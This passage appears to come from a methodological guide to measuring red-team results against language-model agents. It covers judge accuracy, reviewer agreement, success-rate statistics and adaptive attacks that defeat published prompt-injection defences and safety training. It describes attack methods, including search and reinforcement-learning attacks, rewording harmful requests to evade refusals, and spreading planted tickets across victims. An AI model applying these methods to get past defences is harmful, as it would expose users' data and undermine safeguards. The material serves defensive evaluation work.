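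A second judge can help find successes that the first one missed. In *AgentRedBench* (2026), one of Anthropic's Haiku models judged 178 attacks and called 86 failures. GPT-5.4 judged the same runs and rated 11 of those 86 as partial successes. Reviewers could read such disagreements first, but they would still need the random sample, because two models can miss the same success.

### Precision falls when attacks rarely succeed

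*Agentic Security* (2026), a study of automated penetration testing, describes a red-teaming tool that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. It explains the problem with Bayes' rule:

precision = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Here π is the share of attempts that really succeed, η is the judge's recall, and φ is the share of failed attempts that the judge wrongly flags as successes. At the help desk, π is about 19%, η is 79% and φ is about 6% (seven of roughly 113 failures). These values give the precision of 75%.

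Suppose the team improves the assistant until only 2% of variants succeed, about the rate that Damianakis and Psounis report for distinct submissions to two injection competitions. If the judge's two error rates stay the same, its precision falls to 21%, so about four of every five flags are false. The simple pattern matching in most red-teaming tools does much worse, since *Agentic Security* puts it at roughly η = 0.9 and φ = 0.3, which would give a precision below 6%. A team therefore has to measure precision again whenever the target changes, and human review matters more as the target gets stronger.

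### How well do automatic judges agree with people?

Studies often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If 95% of attacks fail, a judge that always answers "failed" agrees with people 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0. A perfect judge has a kappa of 1.

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two small Llama models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled 48 of the responses as successful attacks. Agreement with the researcher's labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.81 for GPT-4o with a prompt that gave criteria for harm and asked for a yes or no answer. The table shows four of the evaluators, with precision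 and recall calculated from the reported errors.

| Evaluator | Successes missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 60% | 85% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 69% | 94% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 82% | 56% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 22% | 27% |

Most of OpenAI Moderation's flags were wrong, but its overall success rate of 5.6% is close to the 4.6% from human labels because its misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. A reviewer who checked only the total would not see these errors.

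The eight evaluators agreed on 89% of the responses, but those responses included only nine of the 48 successes. The other 39 were among the responses on which the evaluators disagreed, so a team that runs several evaluators should send such responses to a person.

Judges do better when the question is narrow and they can see what happened. In *SynChain* (2026), which attacks agents that operate computers, the judge received evidence of what the agent had executed. People who reviewed 100 runs without knowing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 96 (κ = 0.91), and all four disagreements were false alarms by the judge. The researchers had drawn the runs regardless of verdict, so the audit could also have revealed misses. For *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), the judge only had to decide whether an answer endorsed a planted falsehood, and a manual review found 98.0% of 150 random verdicts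 correct. The judge also repeated 99.1% of its verdicts in a second run, but these could include repeated mistakes.

The choice of judge also matters. *ATTCK-R* (2026) compared three judges on 279 conversations that two doctoral students in cybersecurity had labelled. The judges' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 86%, 66% and 62%.

### Searches that exploit the judge

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On average, four other automatic judges did only slightly better than chance at telling those 1,437 from the rest.

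The first judge had already flagged every response in the set as a successful attack. The set therefore lacked the failed attacks that are easy to recognise, and the four judges would probably do better on an ordinary mix of responses. The researchers left out unflagged responses to save labelling time, so the set also can't be used to measure how many successes the first judge missed.

The study's warning about automated searches is more relevant to the help desk. An attack that samples thousands of responses has thousands of chances to trigger a false alarm, and part of its reported success came from these false alarms. The mutation loop that produced the team's variants has the same weakness, because it keeps whatever the judge scores as a success. If the judge wrongly counts quoted marker words as successes, later rounds will contain more and more variants that make the assistant quote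 them. A reviewer should confirm at least some of the successes in each round before they become new seeds.

### Checking labels for attack types

Red teams also use models to label how an attack works, which is separate from judging whether it succeeded. Two studies described earlier had people check these labels. In their audit of 932 papers, Iyer and colleagues had two experts review 200 of the model's classifications, and 92.0% were correct. Accuracy was lowest for attacks that extract private information, where 11 of 15 were correct.

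The two experts also labelled 115 of the attacks independently. Their kappa was 0.70 when they had to agree on one of the taxonomy's 507 entries, and 0.84 when they only had to agree on one of 24 broad cells. In 29 of their 34 disagreements over the exact entry, one expert had accepted the model's label and the other had proposed a more specific one. Reviewers who see a model's label first may accept it when a more specific label would be better, so the help-desk team should hide the model's label until reviewers have chosen their own.

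For AutoPI, Damianakis and Psounis report that a single call to the labelling model had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 for sub-techniques. They built the reference labels from trial runs on 64 texts. The runs disagreed on 120 labels, and one author settled these without knowing which run produced which label. Damianakis and Psounis describe no human check of the labels on which the runs agreed, so the reference labels may include mistakes that all the runs made. The figures are therefore weaker evidence than a comparison with labels people assigned from scratch.

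### Disagreement between reviewers

People also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) had two people label 288 model outputs as harmful or not, and they agreed on 76.0%. GPT-5-mini agreed with one of them on 82.3% and with the other on 81.2%. The paper treats this as support for using the model as a judge. However, the two people disagreed on about a quarter of the outputs, so their labels are a weak standard for testing a judge, and no model could fully agree with both.

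Frequent disagreement among reviewers often means that the definition of success is vague. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Some evaluators counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, while others required content that could plausibly do damage. In their own labels, Wan and colleagues counted instructions for a weapon even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if someone might believe it.

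The help-desk team needs these kinds of rules before the run. It must decide, for example, whether an attack counts as successful if the assistant tries to send a record but the mail server rejects the message. Two reviewers can then label the same cases separately, and a third person can settle any disagreements. The team should keep the original labels, because repeated disagreement over one kind of case shows where the rule needs revising.

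### Expertise and language

A written rule doesn't help a reviewer who cannot check the facts. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would run, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country. Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team found language models adequate judges for simple tasks such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. In several operations, they had to ask specialists to assess the content.

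Language matters here because 40 of the 140 variants are translations. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared verdicts on responses in ten languages. Out of just over 300 responses in each language, GPT-4o classed none as invalid in English, 94 in Swahili and 139 in Javanese. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern. A team that drops invalid results could lose a large share of its tests in such languages without noticing.

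People checked 300 of the study's outputs and marked 136 unsafe, while GPT-4o marked 150. The study calls this closely consistent, but totals can match even when many individual verdicts differ, as happened with OpenAI Moderation. The help desk should have someone who reads Spanish review the Spanish results, including some that the judge did not flag. Translating the answers back into English is cheaper, but the translation may remove the detail that makes an answer safe or unsafe.

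### People and programs as attackers

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models in the winter of 2022–23. They described a manual activity that relied on curiosity and sharing ideas. Microsoft's team has since moved from fully manual testing to testing with PyRIT, its open-source tool for generating attacks, running them and scoring the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the tool covers more risks and helps estimate how often a failure occurs, but they leave it to people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and define new harms.

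Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, compared manual and automated attacks on 30 language-model challenges on Crucible, a public platform. They analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users. Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for users who attacked manually. A program verified each solution, so these rates do not depend on a model judge.

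The gap does not measure the effect of automation alone. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones, and people who write attack scripts may be more skilled or persistent. Mulla and colleagues also point out that users have little reason to automate an easy challenge. They used timing and content to infer who had used automation, partly with the help of model judges. They work for Dreadnode, the company that runs the platform.

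The examples show the strengths of automated and human attacks. One automated session read a hidden database table on its 614th attempt, using a slightly misspelled table name. Few people would have continued that long. In another challenge, a person obtained a secret on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a riddle.

A help-desk team can combine manual and automated attacks by having people invent constructions and programs vary them. A short manual session is a sensible first step because successful manual attacks were usually faster than automated ones, though the paper gives inconsistent figures for how much faster.

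### Fatigue and disturbing material

As attacks succeed less often, reviewers spend more time reading failures. At a 2% success rate, a random sample contains about 49 failures for each success, and a tired reviewer can easily miss the success. The team can limit session length and mix in a few cases with known answers. If a reviewer starts to get these wrong, the team should pause the session and recheck the recent verdicts.

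Reviewing marker-word tests is dull but harmless, while jailbreak tests can expose reviewers to large amounts of violent or abusive text. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend letting staff step away when they need to and providing mental health support. Automatic sorting can reduce exposure by sending people only the uncertain cases and a small random sample. People must still read some of this text to check the automated judge's decisions.

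### Handling confirmed attacks

A report of a confirmed attack needs the exact text, where the tester placed it, the model version and settings, the number of successes and attempts, and evidence of the effect. These details would also help a real attacker, so the team should restrict access to the full record and describe the attack only in general terms elsewhere.

The finding then goes to whoever can fix the weakness. If the Spanish ticket triggers the e-mail tool, the help desk's developers can limit the addresses the tool accepts. If the model follows the same text in other applications, the model's supplier also needs to know. If a test exposes real data, the team should report it immediately and stop testing until the owner has contained the leak.

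When the flaw is in another company's product, testers normally report it privately and agree on a publication date that leaves time for a repair. Microsoft published its public advisory on EchoLeak about five months after the first report. Delay protects users from copycats but also leaves them unaware of a risk they could reduce themselves, for example by switching off a feature. If the repair is slow, the supplier can publish a temporary workaround without the attack text.

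After the repair, the team reruns the original attack, several close variants and some ordinary requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeating this cycle until the system resists a wide range of attacks. A filter that blocks the Spanish ticket might still allow a Portuguese one, or it might stop a Spanish-speaking customer from reporting a broken printer.

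## What does an attack success rate show?

An attack success rate measures how well one attacker, with one budget, did against one version of a system. The help-desk team estimates that about 27 of its 140 variants worked, or 19%. The company can't tell from that figure how likely a persistent attacker is to extract a record, because they can open a hundred tickets and reword each one after the last has failed.

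### Success per attempt and per scenario

Unlike a rate per attempt, a rate per scenario rises with the number of attempts the attacker makes in each one. Damianakis and Psounis therefore write it as ASR@k, the share of scenarios broken within the first k attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p and the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

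With p = 2%, the chance of at least one success is 18% within 10 attempts, 64% within 50 and 87% within 100.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Sending the same weak text again adds little to the chance of success, so the formula can overstate the risk. It can also understate the risk, because an attacker who learns from failures has a better chance on later attempts.

Scenarios differ too, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. Climbing the Hill broke 42.6% of AgentDojo scenarios on its first attempt but only 87.4% within a hundred attempts. The formula predicts more than 99% within ten. Some scenarios may be unbreakable because the model cannot complete the attacker's task even when the user asks for it directly.

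### How two systems swap rank

Suppose the team compares two versions of the assistant. With version A, every attempt in every scenario has a 2% chance of success. With version B, attempts have a 50% chance in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the rest. The table shows the expected share of scenarios broken.

| Attempts per scenario | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
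| 10 | 18% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Version A scores better than B in a test with one attempt per scenario, but worse in a test with a hundred. Version B is probably also easier to fix, because all its failures occur in a tenth of the scenarios.

The ranking of attackers can change in the same way. On the first attempt, PIMiner succeeded in 31.9% of AgentDojo scenarios, about three times as many as AutoPI's fixed seed. AutoPI later overtook it by rewriting the seed, and used less compute in total. AutoPI made 601 attempts per scenario and PIMiner made 32, because each PIMiner attempt uses about 24 times as much compute. Comparing attackers at equal numbers of attempts can therefore give a different winner than comparing them at equal compute.

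### What zero successes prove

If n independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of p at which that result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1% after 0 successes in 300 attempts, and 14% after 0 in 20. Even with a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts.

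The 300 attempts have to be separate trials. If the team runs 30 texts ten times each, and each text always produces the same result, the team has only 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%.

The bound also covers only attacks like those tested. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack text never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but an automated attacker that revised its texts succeeded against the same model in 75% of scenarios.

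### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that most defences look strong only because their developers tested them on fixed or weak attacks. They attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero. For each defence they picked the methods that seemed most likely to work from four:

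- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, using the target's responses and another model's scores, for up to 800 queries per scenario.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, an attacker model had 32 sessions of five rounds for each case, and training updated it between sessions.
- The gradient attack used the target model's internal calculations to optimise a string of tokens. They tried it on only one defence.
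- More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Eight of the defences protect agents from prompt injection, and the researchers tested these on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives the results of the fixed text and the search attack. The defences in the table used Gemini 2.5 Pro, except Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Fixed text | Search attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
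|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filters text with a classifier | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 26% | 94% | 72% |
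| PIGuard | Filters text with a classifier | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a commercial Google product | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Reinforcement learning attacks defeated the other four defences. They succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method, both of which aim to stop jailbreaks. They also succeeded every time against StruQ. Data Sentinel checks whether a detector model can still repeat a secret word after reading the suspicious text. The attacks evaded this check every time and made the target perform a different task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence.

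Adaptation explains only part of the difference from the original papers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the success rate of the fixed text only from 30% to 28%, so it gave little protection even before the attacker adapted. The choice of model also matters. The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise those rates but did not test this.

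Knowing the defence helped the attacker in at least one case. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search attack had a 76% success rate against MELON without any information about the defence and 95% with a full description of it.

### What the human attackers add

Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search attack. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search attack.

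The competition also shows how much the two kinds of rate can differ. Participants beat every challenge, but with MELON in place, no more than 2.4% of their submissions succeeded against any model.

Rates per submission can also mislead when participants resubmit attacks that already work. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Shorter attacks earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep trimming and resubmitting a working attack, and each further success raised the rate. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Spotlighting made the model weaker.

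### The effect of adapting to the defence

An attack can succeed because it is strong in general or because the attacker designed it for a particular defence. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, separates these two causes for part of its data. Its adaptive attacks had success rates above 50% against all eight agent defences tested, which included detectors, warnings in the prompt, rewording of outside text, and fine-tuning on attacks.

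For two of the defences, the researchers compared an optimised string that ignored the defence with one designed to get past it.

| Defence | Agent model | Ignoring the defence | Designed for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter | Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording | Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 54% |

Both strings came from numerical optimisation, so the adaptation probably explains most of the gap. A team that had tried only the general string on the Llama agent would have concluded that rewording was a good defence.

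Zhan and colleagues used 100 cases from InjecAgent and two small models that are now old, and they ran only six of the defences on Llama. The attacker had full access to the model, the defence and the prompts. The researchers tested each defence alone, so a combination might resist attacks better, and they did not measure how the defences affected ordinary tasks.

### Are these attackers realistic?

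Most real attackers know less than a red team and try less often. Damianakis and Psounis do not offer their success rates as estimates of real-world risk. They concede that an outsider rarely knows how a company has set up its agent, and that every failed attempt risks detection. At the help desk, for example, 800 strange tickets from one address would surely attract attention.

This objection is right about forecasts but weaker as a defence of the products. MELON failed in 76% of scenarios against an attacker who knew nothing about it. The search attack rarely needed its full budget. In the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. An attacker may be able to make those queries in private, on a copy of the same model or through their own account, and send only the text that worked.

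Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If a planted sentence works on 0.2% of help desks and a criminal mails it to 1,000 of them, about two will leak a record, even though each company receives only one ticket.

Adaptive success rates are therefore a good guide to whether a defence would stop a determined attacker, but they predict the number of incidents next year poorly. The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks may also be closing for some models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the adaptive attackers described earlier did little better than the fixed seed.

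### Giveaway wording in safety datasets

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, suspected that models refuse many of the harmful requests in fixed datasets because of their wording. Phrases such as "without getting caught" are common in these datasets, but someone planning real harm would probably avoid them.

Golchin and Wetter examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of requests, and found many near-copies. More than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests were almost identical to another one. At a looser similarity threshold, about 11% of its requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school maths problems. After removing duplicates, they had 207 requests from AdvBench. They kept all 200 from HarmBench and added 288 from a third set, StrongREJECT.

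They then rewrote the requests to remove the giveaway wording and keep the harmful aim, and tested ten models on each set.

| Dataset | Original wording | Giveaway wording removed |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

These are averages over the ten models. A rewritten request counted as a success only if the answer was unsafe and usable in practice, a stricter standard than the one for the original wording.

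The increase is too large to dismiss, but it may not come from the missing words alone. Golchin and Wetter also use their rewriting as a jailbreak, so it may weaken a model's safety training in other ways. In addition, GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers. If it failed to detect that a rewrite had changed a request's aim, it could make the same mistake as judge.

Even without the rewriting, the duplicates make the upper bound on the success rate too low. If a model refused all 520 AdvBench requests, the formula for zero successes would give a bound of 0.6%. Counting only the 207 distinct requests raises it to 1.4%.

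### What fixed test sets are good for

A high success rate on a fixed set of attacks shows that known attacks work. A low rate is ambiguous because the model may be robust or, as Ye and colleagues warn, may only recognise known attacks. Damianakis and Psounis add that as models improve, a fixed benchmark increasingly measures how outdated its attack texts are.

Fixed sets are still useful for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after each change. They take little effort to run, and because the attacks stay the same, a rise in the success rate points to a change in the system. The help-desk team could rerun its 140 variants after every update and set aside a separate budget for an attacker that adapts to the current version. It should report the two success rates separately. It also needs to replace some of the fixed variants regularly, especially if developers have used them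 for training.

### What a report must state

Two success rates are comparable only if the tests behind them match in the ways that affect the result.

| Item to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Target version | With Spotlighting, the search attack succeeded in 99% of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. |
| Defences in place | On Llama 3.3 70B, PIGuard lowered the search attack's success rate from 100% to 61%. |
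| Attacker's knowledge | A description of MELON raised the success rate against it from 76% to 95%. |
| Attempt budget | A 2% chance per attempt becomes 87% within 100 independent attempts. The cost of each attempt belongs here too. |
| Judge | Readers need its definition of success and its measured error rates to correct the result. |
| Scenario set | Climbing the Hill broke 96.9% of scenarios in three AgentDojo suites and 75.2% in the fourth. |
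| Uncertainty | A rate from 40 scenarios is much less precise than one from 4,000. |
| Cost to normal use | PIGuard had the lowest success rate under the search attack, but the agent completed 39% of ordinary tasks instead of 74%. |

Technique coverage, described earlier, belongs beside the rate.

A usable result for the help desk might read as follows, though the figures here are invented. An attacker who could see the assistant's replies but not its system prompt had up to 100 attempts in each of 40 ticket scenarios against the September build with its input filter on. The fake record reached the test mailbox in six scenarios, or 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 29%. The filter lowered the share of ordinary requests completed from 82% to 79%.

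The interval uses the 40 scenarios as its sample size, even though the team made as many as 4,000 attempts, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. The interval is wide enough that a rival product with a 20% rate on a similar test could easily be just as safe.
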